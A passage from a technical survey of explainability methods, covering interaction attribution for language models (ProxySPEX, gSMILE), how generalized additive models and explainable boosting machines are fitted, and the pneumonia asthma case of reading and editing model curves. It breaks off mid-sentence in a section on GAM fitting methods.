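The HotpotQA rows also seem to conflict with ContextCite, whose linear surrogate works well on the same dataset, partly because the two use different measures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether the surrogate ranks altered contexts in the right order. A surrogate can do that and still get the size of the effects wrong, which lowers R². Cohen-Wang and colleagues also explained one sentence of an answer at a time.

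### Fewer queries

Most users will not pay for 30,000 runs of a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a set of inputs has a large coefficient, smaller sets within it usually do too, such as the pairs within a set of three words. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one member from an important set left another important set more than 80% of the time.

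Boosted trees suit this pattern because they split on one feature and then, within each branch, on other features that matter there. ProxySPEX queries the language model on random copies, trains boosted trees to predict the scores, and extracts the coefficients F(T) from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to preserve the trees' fidelity.

For a context of 100 sentences, Butler and colleagues' budgets for ProxySPEX come to between 1,300 and 5,300 queries, compared with about 31,000 for SPEX and 32 for ContextCite. ProxySPEX was about three to five times faster than SPEX, a smaller improvement than the reduction in queries. Across four datasets, its fidelity was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a Lasso without interactions, and the gap widened with more queries because the Lasso stopped improving. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees do badly if a large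 interaction has no smaller ones inside it.

ProxySPEX reports the interactions in the trees, which are not exactly those in the language model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction estimated from the trees' errors. The resulting method, ProxySHAP, came closer than ProxySPEX to the true interaction values across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data. But the correction is noisy. For interactions among k of n features, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of queries. With 100 sentences as features, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

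SPEX can also help build a GAM. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied SPEX to TabPFN, a large neural network for tables, and added the interactions SPEX found most often to an explainable boosting machine. On 79 small datasets, these interactions generally improved predictions more than those the standard procedure chose. All the tables had fewer than ten columns, so SPEX's 500 queries per row could cover nearly every combination of columns.

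### Measuring distance by meaning

LIME's text distance ignores which words are missing. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) replaces it with the *Word Mover's Distance*, the smallest total distance that the words of one text must move to become the words of another, when words with similar meanings are placed close together. The method, gSMILE, uses this distance to weight each altered prompt by its closeness to the original and to measure how much the answer changes. A weighted linear regression then predicts that change from the words present in the prompt. gSMILE doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with models that return only text. However, a distance has no direction, so a large coefficient shows that a word affects the answer but not which answer it favours.

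The evidence for gSMILE is thin. For the question "What is the meaning of life?", the surrogate's R² fell from 0.71 with 32 altered prompts to 0.43 with 256 on OpenAI's GPT, and from 0.71 to 0.24 on Meta's Llama. Six words allow only 64 combinations, so the larger samples had to repeat some. Dehghani also tested stability by adding a meaningless symbol to the end of ten prompts. The average Jaccard index between the original and new explanations was 0.62 for GPT, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Anthropic's Claude, which is low given that the symbol should not affect the explanation.

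Dehghani chose the distance partly because it gave a higher R² than cosine distance, 0.71 against 0.32. This comparison is hard to interpret because changing how the answers are compared also changes what the surrogate has to predict.

### Dependence without mechanism

Kang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that it may have overfitted to the familiar puzzle. This is plausible, but the interaction shows only that the answer depends on those four words together, which could also happen if the model had not memorised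 the puzzle but reasoned badly about trolleys.

Butler and colleagues make the same distinction between finding which combinations of inputs matter, which ProxySPEX does, and explaining how the model computes with them. They also applied ProxySPEX inside a model, switching off attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) instead of words. This identified which heads the model's accuracy depended on, but not what those heads computed.

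Interactions are also harder to understand than a list of weights. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) graded SPEX on five levels of evidence. They gave it partial credit on three and no credit on two, partly because researchers struggle to interpret complex combinations of words. Yu co-authored SPEX, which makes the low marks more persuasive.

Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John, so the altered prompt loses the information about Charlie and also falsely implies that John visits San Francisco. Replacing the sentence with a placeholder avoids this but gives the model a prompt unlike ordinary writing. Such changes in meaning are common when half the sentences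 are missing, as in a typical ContextCite sample, and the surrogate cannot separate their effects from the effect of losing information.

A sentence in the answer can also depend on an earlier one. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite scores the second sentence with the first already in place. The age follows from the birth year in the answer, so ContextCite may not attribute the age to the passage that supplied the year.

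## How a generalized additive model is built and fitted

LIME fits a new surrogate for every prediction that someone wants explained. A generalized additive model needs fitting only once, to a whole table of data, and it then makes every prediction itself. Caruana and colleagues write the model as

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

E[y] is the expected outcome for a case with these features. For a batch of concrete, it is an average strength. If y is 1 for patients with heart disease and 0 for the rest, it is the probability of heart disease. The constant β₀ and the shape functions f are the same as before, and g is the *link function*, which converts the expected outcome to a scale on which contributions can be added.

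### The link function and the constant

The link function usually leaves a quantity such as concrete strength unchanged and converts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome into log-odds. Log-odds can take any value, as can the sum of the model's terms. Hastie and Tibshirani also use log-odds because they confine a population's overall risk to the constant, β₀. If a second clinic has sicker patients but the features affect risk in the same way there, it can keep every curve and change only β₀.

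The equation does not fix the height of each curve, because adding 5 to the whole age curve and subtracting 5 from the whole cholesterol curve gives exactly the same predictions. Modelers therefore usually require each curve to average zero over the training data. A value of +0.3 at age 70 then means that age adds 0.3 more to the predicted log-odds at 70 than it does on average across the patients. The constant becomes the average of the patients' predicted log-odds, which generally differs from the log-odds of their average risk.

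Suppose β₀ is −2.197, the log-odds of a risk of 0.1. The model then predicts a risk of 0.1 when every curve equals zero for a patient. The table shows how the prediction changes as one feature after another contributes +1.

| Sum of contributions | Log-odds | Odds | Probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.197 | 0.11 | 0.100 | |
| +1 | −1.197 | 0.30 | 0.232 | +0.132 |
| +2 | −0.197 | 0.82 | 0.451 | +0.219 |
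| +3 | 0.803 | 2.23 | 0.691 | +0.240 |
| +4 | 1.803 | 6.07 | 0.858 | +0.168 |

Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by 2.72, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. A shape function's axis therefore can't be in percentage points, and age doesn't add a fixed number of percentage points to a patient's risk. For example, if the risk starts at about 10%, and age and blood pressure each add 1 to the log-odds regardless of order, whichever is counted first adds 13 percentage points to the risk and the other adds 22.

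With three or more possible outcomes, each feature has a separate curve for each outcome. These curves are harder to read, as Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*. The curve for one outcome can rise while that outcome's probability falls, if the curves for the other outcomes rise faster.

### Splines and backfitting

With a single feature, fitting a GAM amounts to drawing a curve through a cloud of points. A standard way to do it is to choose the curve f that minimises

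$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \int f''(x)^2\,dx.$$

The first term measures how far the curve misses the data. The second measures how much it bends, because f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If λ is zero, the curve can pass through every point and reproduce all the noise, and as λ grows very large, the curve approaches a straight line. For values in between, the best curve is a *natural cubic spline*, made of cubic pieces that meet without a kink at the data points and continue as straight lines beyond the first and last points. Software commonly picks λ by estimating how well each candidate curve would predict points left out of the fit.

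Hastie and Tibshirani used a simpler smoother in 1986. It estimates the height of the curve at a point by fitting a straight line to the nearest data points and reading off the line's value there. They chose the size of the neighbourhood by leaving out each point in turn and predicting it from the others. They accepted a larger neighbourhood, which gives a smoother curve, if it raised the prediction error by less than 1%.

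Nobody can smooth over many features at once in this way, because a patient has hardly any near neighbours in eleven dimensions. Cutting each of eleven features into four ranges makes about four million combinations, and Padmanabhan and colleagues' heart data has 1,189 patients. This was Hastie and Tibshirani's main reason for adding up one-feature curves. They fitted the curves by *backfitting*:

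1. Set β₀ to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Take one feature. From each outcome, subtract β₀ and the current readings of all the other curves.
3. Smooth what is left against this feature. The result is the feature's new curve.
4. Do the same for each of the other features.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the squared error stops falling.

The repetition matters when features are correlated. Suppose that the outcome is x₁ + x₂, that both features have mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is 0.5, and that the smoother fits straight lines. On the first pass, x₁ gets a slope of 1.5 because it picks up half of x₂'s effect. Fitting x₂ to what is left then gives it a slope of 0.75. The second pass moves the slopes to 1.125 and 0.938, and the third to 1.031 and 0.984. Each pass removes three quarters of the remaining error, but would remove only about a tenth if the correlation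 were 0.95.

In *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989) showed that backfitting is the Gauss-Seidel method, an old procedure for solving simultaneous equations. The method solves for one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. They also proved that backfitting converges for a class of smoothers that includes cubic splines.

Yes-or-no outcomes need one more device, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite and there is nothing to subtract the curves from. Hastie and Tibshirani replace each outcome with

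$$z = \eta + \frac{y-p}{p(1-p)},$$

where η is the model's current log-odds for the patient and p is the matching probability. If p is 0.1, z is 7.8 for a patient who turns out to be sick and −3.3 for one who is healthy. If one in ten such patients is sick, these values average −2.197, and the model has no reason to move. The algorithm backfits the curves to the z's, giving each patient the weight p(1−p), then recalculates p and repeats until the fit stops improving.

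One of their examples used data on 306 women who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The model predicted five-year survival from age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. The *deviance*, which measures misfit, was 353.7 with a constant alone, 328.8 with a straight line for each predictor and 308.2 with a curve for each. Other statisticians had already studied plots of the same data and worked out a formula by hand, with a cubic in age and a logarithm of the node count. The formula fitted slightly better, with a deviance of 302.3, partly because it also included an interaction. The automatic curves had very similar shapes to the formula's terms, though nobody had specified a cubic or a logarithm in the algorithm.

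Splines give smooth curves, which suit a risk that builds up gradually with age. But a spline turns a sudden jump into a slope, and the reader cannot tell from the graph that there was a jump.

### Boosting small trees

*Boosting* builds a model out of many small corrections, each fitted to the errors that remain. When Lou and colleagues compared ways of fitting GAMs in 2012, the most accurate was to boost shallow trees one feature at a time, which is the basis of the explainable boosting machine. For a yes-or-no outcome, with the settings that Zhang and colleagues recommend, the procedure runs as follows:

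1. Sort each numerical feature into bins, and start with flat curves.
2. Take one feature, and compute every patient's residual y − p.
3. Draw 100 random resamples of the patients. On each, grow a tree with three leaves that predicts the residual from this feature alone.
4. Average the 100 trees, multiply the average by a learning rate of 0.01 and add it to the feature's curve.
5. Go on to the next feature, and return to the first one after the last.
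6. Stop when the error on held-out patients no longer falls, or after 5,000 rounds.

Each tree splits the feature's range at two points and assigns a number to each of the three stretches. That number is the sum of the residuals in the stretch divided by the sum of p(1−p), where p is the model's current predicted risk for each patient. Suppose a stretch holds 100 patients, the model currently gives each a risk of 0.1, and 20 of them are sick. The residuals sum to 20 − 10 = 10, the values of p(1−p) sum to 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9, and the tree's value is 10/9, or about 1.11. With a learning rate of 0.01, the curve rises there by about 0.011.

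For the heart data's eleven features, 5,000 rounds would produce 5.5 million trees. Nobody has to read them, because the trees for age, for example, use only age and add up to one list with one number per age bin. To make a prediction, the software looks up one number for each feature and adds them to the constant.

According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of an open-source package that fits EBMs, the steps are tiny because the order of the features does not matter when the learning rate is very low. In the example with x₁ + x₂, backfitting's first pass gave x₁ twice the slope of x₂ only because x₁ came first. Boosting with straight lines and a learning rate of 0.01 would give them nearly equal slopes in the first round, 0.0150 for x₁ and 0.0149 for x₂.

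Averaging over resamples, known as *bagging*, reduces the noise in the curves. An analyst can also repeat the entire fit on different resamples and see how much each curve moves. Caruana and colleagues used 100 rounds of bagging to draw error bars of one standard deviation around their curves. They chose these wide bars because bagging tends to understate the uncertainty of complex models.

The default settings have changed over the years. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the package's page on models that predict quantities, they are now up to 1,024 bins, a learning rate of 0.04, and 16 complete fits averaged together, with no resampling inside each step. Since February 2024, the software has also spent some steps on whichever feature would improve the fit most, instead of rotating strictly through the features, and has begun with rounds that smooth the curves. According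 to the page, these changes can alter the graphs, so two EBMs trained on the same table with different versions of the package may produce different curves.

Fitting takes longer than making predictions but is still manageable. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) report that fitting with default settings took 22 seconds on a small heart-disease dataset and about four minutes on a census dataset.

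EBM curves are step functions, flat within each bin and able to jump from one bin to the next. If a hospital treats patients differently from age 65, the curve can jump at exactly that age. A bin with few patients can also produce a step by chance, so readers need the error bars and the number of patients in the bin to judge whether a step is real.

### One neural network per feature

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each feature its own small neural network, which takes in that feature's value and puts out one number. The model adds the outputs and a constant, and converts the sum to a prediction. Training then works as it does for any neural network:

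1. Make predictions for a batch of patients and measure the error.
2. Use backpropagation to find how each weight in every network affects the error.
3. Change all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. Repeat with new batches until the error on held-out patients stops falling.
5. Run each network over the range of its feature, subtract the average output, add that average to the constant and plot the result.

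Training adjusts all the curves at once rather than cycling through the features. Nobody needs to examine the network's weights afterward, because the network has only one input and the plot in step 5 shows everything it does.

The networks can take on almost any shape, which is a danger on a small dataset. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, tested this kind of model using networks with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. Each such network has 6,401 adjustable numbers, so eleven have about 70,000, which is a lot for 1,189 patients. *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines*, a 2020 paper on a related additive model, notes that smaller networks are less likely to fit noise but may be unable to form the right curve.

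The curves in a neural additive model are continuous and often look smooth, though the basic design doesn't penalise bends as the spline's second term does. A jump tends to appear as a steep slope. But neural additive models fit easily into larger systems that also train by backpropagation. Agarwal and colleagues used this to predict several outcomes with a single model, which packages for splines or boosted trees don't usually allow.

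### Adding pairs of features

A GAM cannot represent the model from the section on LIME's coefficients that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features, A and B, is above its median. Each feature is useless on its own, so both curves come out flat, and the GAM predicts 0.5 for everyone. A GA2M can represent it because it has terms for selected pairs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

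A formula that multiplies features does not always need a pair term. Lou and colleagues give the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm splits into 2 log x₁ + log x₃, which two single-feature curves can represent, so only x₂ and x₃ interact. The choice of link function matters for the same reason, since effects that multiply the odds add in log-odds.

Pairs of features are hard to choose because there are so many candidates. Eleven features make 55 pairs, and 5,000 make about 12.5 million. The most thorough method would add the best pair, refit the whole model and search again, but this takes too long on large tables. Lou and colleagues therefore fit the one-feature curves first, hold them fixed, and look for pairs in the residuals, the part of the outcome that the curves don't explain.

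A method called FAST ranks the pairs of features. For each pair, it makes one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and records the lowest squared error. The pairs that reduce the error most rank highest.

In the either-or model, every residual is +0.5 or −0.5, so the squares of the 400 residuals add up to 100. Cutting A and B at their medians gives two quadrants where every residual is −0.5 and two where every residual is +0.5, so the squared error falls to 0. Pairing A with an unrelated feature would leave it close to 100.

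FAST is quick because it goes through the data only once per pair, storing running totals that it then uses to calculate the error for any cuts. With 10,000 cases and ten features, Lou and colleagues ranked all 45 pairs in less than a second, after about ten seconds spent mostly on fitting the curves. Grove, probably the most accurate method at the time, took almost a week.

The cases came from an artificial formula with 11 true interactions. FAST put ten of them at the top of its list but ranked the eleventh below a pair that did not interact. Larger searches are harder; when Lou and colleagues generated formulas with 100 features, which give 4,950 candidate pairs, FAST needed a million cases or more to produce a good ranking.

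Correlated features also cause false positives. If x₁ and x₂ interact and x₆ closely follows x₁, then x₂ and x₆ will also seem to interact. Lou and colleagues tested this with a correlation of 0.95, and the false pair was on the resulting list. But when they fitted the listed pairs together, the false pair's importance shrank quickly, because the true pair explained the same residuals better. They measured a term's importance by the standard deviation of its contributions across the data, which works for both curves and pairs.

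There is no fixed rule for how many pairs to keep. Lou and colleagues based the number on available computing power and used up to 1,000, far more than anyone would read. Caruana and colleagues chose the number by cross-validation, testing on held-out patients, and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs in their pneumonia model. By default, InterpretML keeps nine pairs for every ten features (a setting of 0.9).

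A heat map shows the result, with one feature on each axis and colour showing how much the pair adds to the two features' individual curves. If a patient's age contributes +0.4, cholesterol contributes +0.3 and the map shows −0.2 for that combination, the three terms add up to +0.5. A blank area means the two curves need no adjustment there, though both features may still matter a great deal. To see the full effect of age for this patient, a reader has to check the age curve and every heat map with age on an axis.

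### Designs from 2026

ParamBoost combines boosting with smooth curves. An ordinary boosted tree splits a feature at a value u and adds one constant below u and another above it, which makes a step. Salvadé and Hillel instead add multiples of (x − u), (x − u)² and (x − u)³. All three terms are zero at u, so the two sides meet. If only the cubic term may change at a split, the slope and curvature also match there, and the curve looks like a spline.

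Such a curve has a slope at every point, which transport planners and economists want because it measures the effect of one more minute or one more pound. Analysts can also require a curve to rise or fall throughout, or to bend in only one direction. Salvadé and Hillel tried this on 81,086 trips in London, with a model that predicts whether people walk, cycle, drive or take public transport. They required that a longer or more expensive journey never make an option more attractive. With all the constraints in place, the prediction loss rose only from 0.6734 to 0.6757. Most of the travel-time curves they plotted hardly changed, but the cycling curve did change.

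The graphs are as easy to read as those of any other GAM, and arguably easier than step-shaped ones. But they lose some of their value as evidence. A constrained curve falls with travel time because the analyst required it to, so the graph can no longer show if the data have the opposite trend. ParamBoost also has no pair terms in this form, and it trains more slowly than an EBM with the same settings.

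The model in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, called CoGA2M, includes every pair of features, so it doesn't need to search for pairs. It represents each feature with several splines, each with 4, 16 or 64 joints, to capture both broad trends and fine detail. For every pair, it multiplies the splines of the two features. Backpropagation trains the whole model together, and a penalty on the size of the terms pushes the unnecessary ones towards zero. After training, the splines for each feature add up to a single curve, so the one-feature graphs remain simple. The drawback is the number of heat maps, which can reach 55 for the heart data, compared with about ten for an EBM with default settings.

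*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) gives each feature several small networks, called "experts". A *gate* mixes their outputs in proportions that depend on all the features, so the contribution of longitude to a house price can depend on latitude. The prediction is still a constant plus one number per feature, but the same longitude can contribute different amounts for different houses. The graph for longitude is therefore a band instead of a curve, and these bands replace heat maps as the main display. The edges of the band are the highest and lowest expert outputs at each longitude, and no house's contribution can fall outside them.

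A penalty for disagreement between the experts controls the width of the bands. Xiong and colleagues measured how additive the model was by the share of a contribution's variance that the feature's own value explains, averaged over the features. With no penalty, this share was 52% on California house prices and the typical error was 0.451. A very strong penalty raised the share to 100%, which makes the model an ordinary GAM, and increased the error to 0.582.

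Xiong and colleagues' model needs one graph per feature and none for pairs, which they argue makes it easier to inspect than a GA2M. However, each graph gives only partial information about a feature's contribution. At the penalty they recommend, a feature's own value explains only 56% of the variance in its contribution. In the house-price example, the band is wide between longitudes −120 and −119, so a reader cannot find longitude's contribution for a particular house without also calculating the gate, which depends on every other feature.

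## Reading and correcting an additive model of pneumonia risk

The best-known argument for reading a model before using it comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia project. Researchers wanted to predict each patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for people who don't need a hospital. They tried several kinds of machine learning, and a neural network was the most accurate. But they decided not to use it on patients, for reasons Caruana and colleagues explain in their 2015 paper.

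### The asthma rule

One of the other methods produced if-then rules, which were less accurate than the network but which anyone could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

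Suppose that 25% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if sent home, but that doctors send all of them to intensive care, where only 5% die. Suppose also that 11% of other patients die. The records contain only the 5% death rate for asthmatics, so an accurate model gives them less than half the risk of everyone else. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to send home would start with the asthmatics, and a quarter of them would die. More records of the same kind would not help, because every additional asthmatic would also have received intensive care.

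The researchers had trained the network on the same data and assumed it had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with asthma, for instance by retraining without the asthmatics, but they worried that they couldn't tell which other groups had a similar problem. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It also had a negative weight for asthma, but they could change that weight to zero or a positive number.

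The doctors' intensive-care explanation for the rule was an informed guess, not the result of a test. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the doctors on the project said this was "probably" what had happened. They added that asthmatics may notice trouble with their breathing earlier and get help sooner.

### Four curves

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They fitted a GA2M with a curve for each of the 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features.

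The age curve is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50. It crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and then levels off. Ignoring pair terms, an 86-year-old has 1.86 times the odds of death of an otherwise identical 40-year-old, because their log-odds differ by 0.62. A doctor would expect this rise, but might be surprised that the curve jumps at 67 and again at 86, and drops after 100. The error bars are fairly narrow around 67, so that jump may be real, and Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement changed people's activity or health insurance. Very few patients were over 95, and the error bars there are wide enough to be consistent with a constant risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop after 100 is mild overfitting, meaning that the curve follows chance variation in the data.

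The asthma curve has only two points, one for yes and one for no. The value for yes is negative, as it was in the 1990s.

Blood urea nitrogen is a blood test whose result can rise when the kidneys are damaged. The model predicts low risk for readings below 30 and higher risk for readings from 50 to 200, which fits medical knowledge. Most patients have a recorded value of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that somebody assumed it was normal. The model also lowers the predicted risk for these patients, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. The reduction at 0 therefore depends on a doctor's judgement, and if a busy clinic skipped the test, its sickest patients would get the same reduction.

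The heart-rate curve is high for very slow rates (10 to 30 beats a minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200), and roughly flat between 40 and 120. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the flat stretch doesn't show that risk is constant there. The recorded value is 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because whoever compiled the records entered every normal rate as 0. At a hospital that entered real heart rates, most patients would fall between 40 and 120.

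Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that this is again because such patients receive early and aggressive care. The rule learner had produced no rule about either condition, so it was reasonable to fear that the network contained other such patterns. This is a weaker argument for GAMs in particular, because the logistic regression of the 1990s also had readable weights, which may have shown the same patterns.

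### Deleting or redrawing a term

Caruana and colleagues propose that an editor can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that the value for asthmatics is positive. Suppose a patient's other terms give a risk of 10% and asthma contributes −0.4 to the log-odds. The model predicts 6.9% with the original term, 10% with the term deleted, and 14.2% with the value redrawn as +0.4. Deleting a term doesn't change the other 55 terms, and because each term averages zero over the training patients, it doesn't change the average log-odds either.

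Deleting the asthma term treats asthma as irrelevant, which no doctor believes. Redrawing it is closer to medical opinion, but an expert has to supply the +0.4, because the records can't show what happens to asthmatics who go without prompt care. Caruana (2017) notes in the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that collecting such data would be unethical.

Caruana advises against removing the asthma column before training, though doing so may seem simpler. Without that column, the model could assign part of asthma's effect to columns that tend to go with it, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. If the column stays in, more of the effect appears in a single curve, where someone editing the model can find it.

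Even then, the edit may be incomplete. It changes one term but not the terms correlated with it, so an asthmatic who also has chronic lung disease still gets the risk reduction for chronic lung disease. Caruana points out that a GA2M can divide a feature's effect between its own curve and its pair terms in many ways without changing any prediction, so deleting the curve may remove only part of the effect. Fitting the single-feature curves first, as the GA2M procedure does, reduces this problem.

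*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) suggests another repair: adding the missing information. If the table recorded whether a patient had recently seen a lung specialist, the retrained model could attribute the benefit of good care to that column, and the asthma curve would probably turn positive. This requires records in which some asthmatics had such care and others did not. A column for intensive care would not help, because a hospital deciding whom to admit doesn't yet know who will receive it.

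### A model with 4,456 terms

An expert can read 56 graphs in an afternoon. The other model in the 2015 paper predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features, including test results and drugs given. It has 4,456 terms, more than anyone will read, so they sort the terms for each patient, from the one that raises the risk most to the one that lowers it most, and look at the top of the list.

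The result resembles a LIME explanation, except that these are the numbers the model adds up to make its prediction. Two example patients each had a predicted probability of 0.93. For one, the four largest contributions came from counts of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, ten in the past six months and four in the past three. For the other, the six largest all came from drugs, including two cancer drugs and a treatment for nausea caused by chemotherapy. From these drugs, a doctor would recognise a patient whose cancer was not responding well.

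The six drugs together add 1.54 to the log-odds of readmission, which multiplies the odds by 4.7 (the paper describes this as a tripling). But going from the base rate of 8.9% to 93% requires an increase of about 4.9 in log-odds, so more than two thirds of the increase comes from terms further down. Caruana and colleagues say that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a patient, which is still a lot to read.

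Sorting also makes an error like the one about asthma harder to notice. A term that wrongly lowers a patient's predicted risk goes to the bottom of the list, and a doctor who reads only the top won't see it.

### Why the curves are not causal effects

If a hospital read the second patient's list as a list of causes, it might try to prevent readmissions by withholding chemotherapy. But the chemotherapy drugs are on the list because the patients who need them are very ill.

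A shape function describes how the predicted outcome differs between patients who differ in one feature but share the others, under the care patients were receiving when the data were collected. It does not describe what would happen if someone changed the feature or the care. Caruana and colleagues note that the curves can also change when an analyst adds or removes other features and retrains the model, even though asthma's effect on the lungs does not depend on which features a hospital records.

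Whether the asthma curve is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana observes that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep it, because it makes the forecast more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without that care. Nobody could tell from the curve alone that the pattern was dangerous, because without its label it would look like any other feature that lowers predicted risk. Doctors recognized the danger because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics and what the model was for.

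People sometimes use causal language even when they have only an association. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality among COVID-19*, a pooled analysis of data from Spain, found an odds ratio of 0.78 for death among COVID-19 patients with asthma. The paper then describes asthma as having "reduced the risk of death by 22%", which presents an association as an effect and lower odds as lower risk. Better care or something else might explain the figure. Rudin and colleagues list as an open question whether GAMs could help researchers identify missing causes such as the special treatment of asthmatics.

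### What editors do with the curves

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a program for editing curves with a mouse. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise or delete it. Working with a physician on the pneumonia model, they deleted the asthma effect, replaced the jump at age 86 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to that of slightly younger ones.

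The program reports how each edit changes accuracy. Raising the curve after 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004, which corresponds to two of the 5,000 loaded patients, both survivors whom the edited model classified as deaths. This check can reveal an accidental edit, but not whether the model has become safer, because the patients used for it had received the same care as everyone else in the data. The program also lists the features in which the affected patients differ most from the rest. Here it showed that a disproportionate number were women, and it left the user to decide what to do with that information.

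Some edits depend on whether people worry more about false alarms or missed cases. In a model for sepsis in children, the physician raised the predicted risk at very low blood pressures, even though many of those readings were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case. Wang and colleagues expect the opposite preference in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

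Seven data scientists tried the program on a model of loan repayment, in which applicants with almost no debt scored worse than those with a little. Five thought this made sense because people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, one because they thought a model should not "punish people with no debt". Another participant preferred to retrain the model because editing it by hand seemed less objective.

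In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours reading all 85 terms of an EBM. They found problems in 33 and removed 18. Their most useful discovery was that five curves for a blood-clotting test no longer applied because the hospital had changed how it measured clotting. The most common problem was that they couldn't interpret a term, and they removed all five pair terms for this reason. They found it hard to decide which terms to remove, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that different reviewers would often disagree.

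The reviewers also tended to invent explanations without clear evidence. This is easy to do. For the drop in pneumonia risk after age 100, Caruana and colleagues suspected overfitting, Weld suggested that centenarians get more aggressive care, and Wang and colleagues mentioned good genes. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes an EBM that detects the tops of strong storms in satellite images. Its developers first attributed a spike in the brightness curve to shadows, but further examination traced it to small, low clouds and darker regions.

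Language models can now help read an additive model's curves. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the pneumonia curves one at a time, as lists of numbers, and asked it to point out anything abnormal. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 flagged a fall in risk at high creatinine levels, where doctors would expect a rise.

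Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested GPT-6 Astra on models of stroke outcomes, some of them EBMs. It could query the models but not look inside them. When Liu and Yang reversed the effect of a known risk factor, it found the fault in 21 of 24 runs. It also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, but only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Checking against later patients is a good way to weed out chance patterns, but the asthma pattern would probably pass, because later asthmatics would go to intensive care too.

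## When shape functions mislead

The doctors who corrected the pneumonia model could see exactly how it used asthma and age. But another GAM fitted to the same patients with different software might have predicted deaths equally well with noticeably different curves.

### Equally accurate models, different curves

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ways of fitting a GAM on ten datasets, ranging from 457 heart patients to 284,807 records in a fraud-detection task. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Four methods had nearly the same average AUC. EBMs and another boosted-tree GAM, built with the XGBoost package, both scored 86.6%, splines scored 86.5%, and FLAM, which penalises jumps and so tends to produce flat stretches in the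 shape functions, scored 86.4%.

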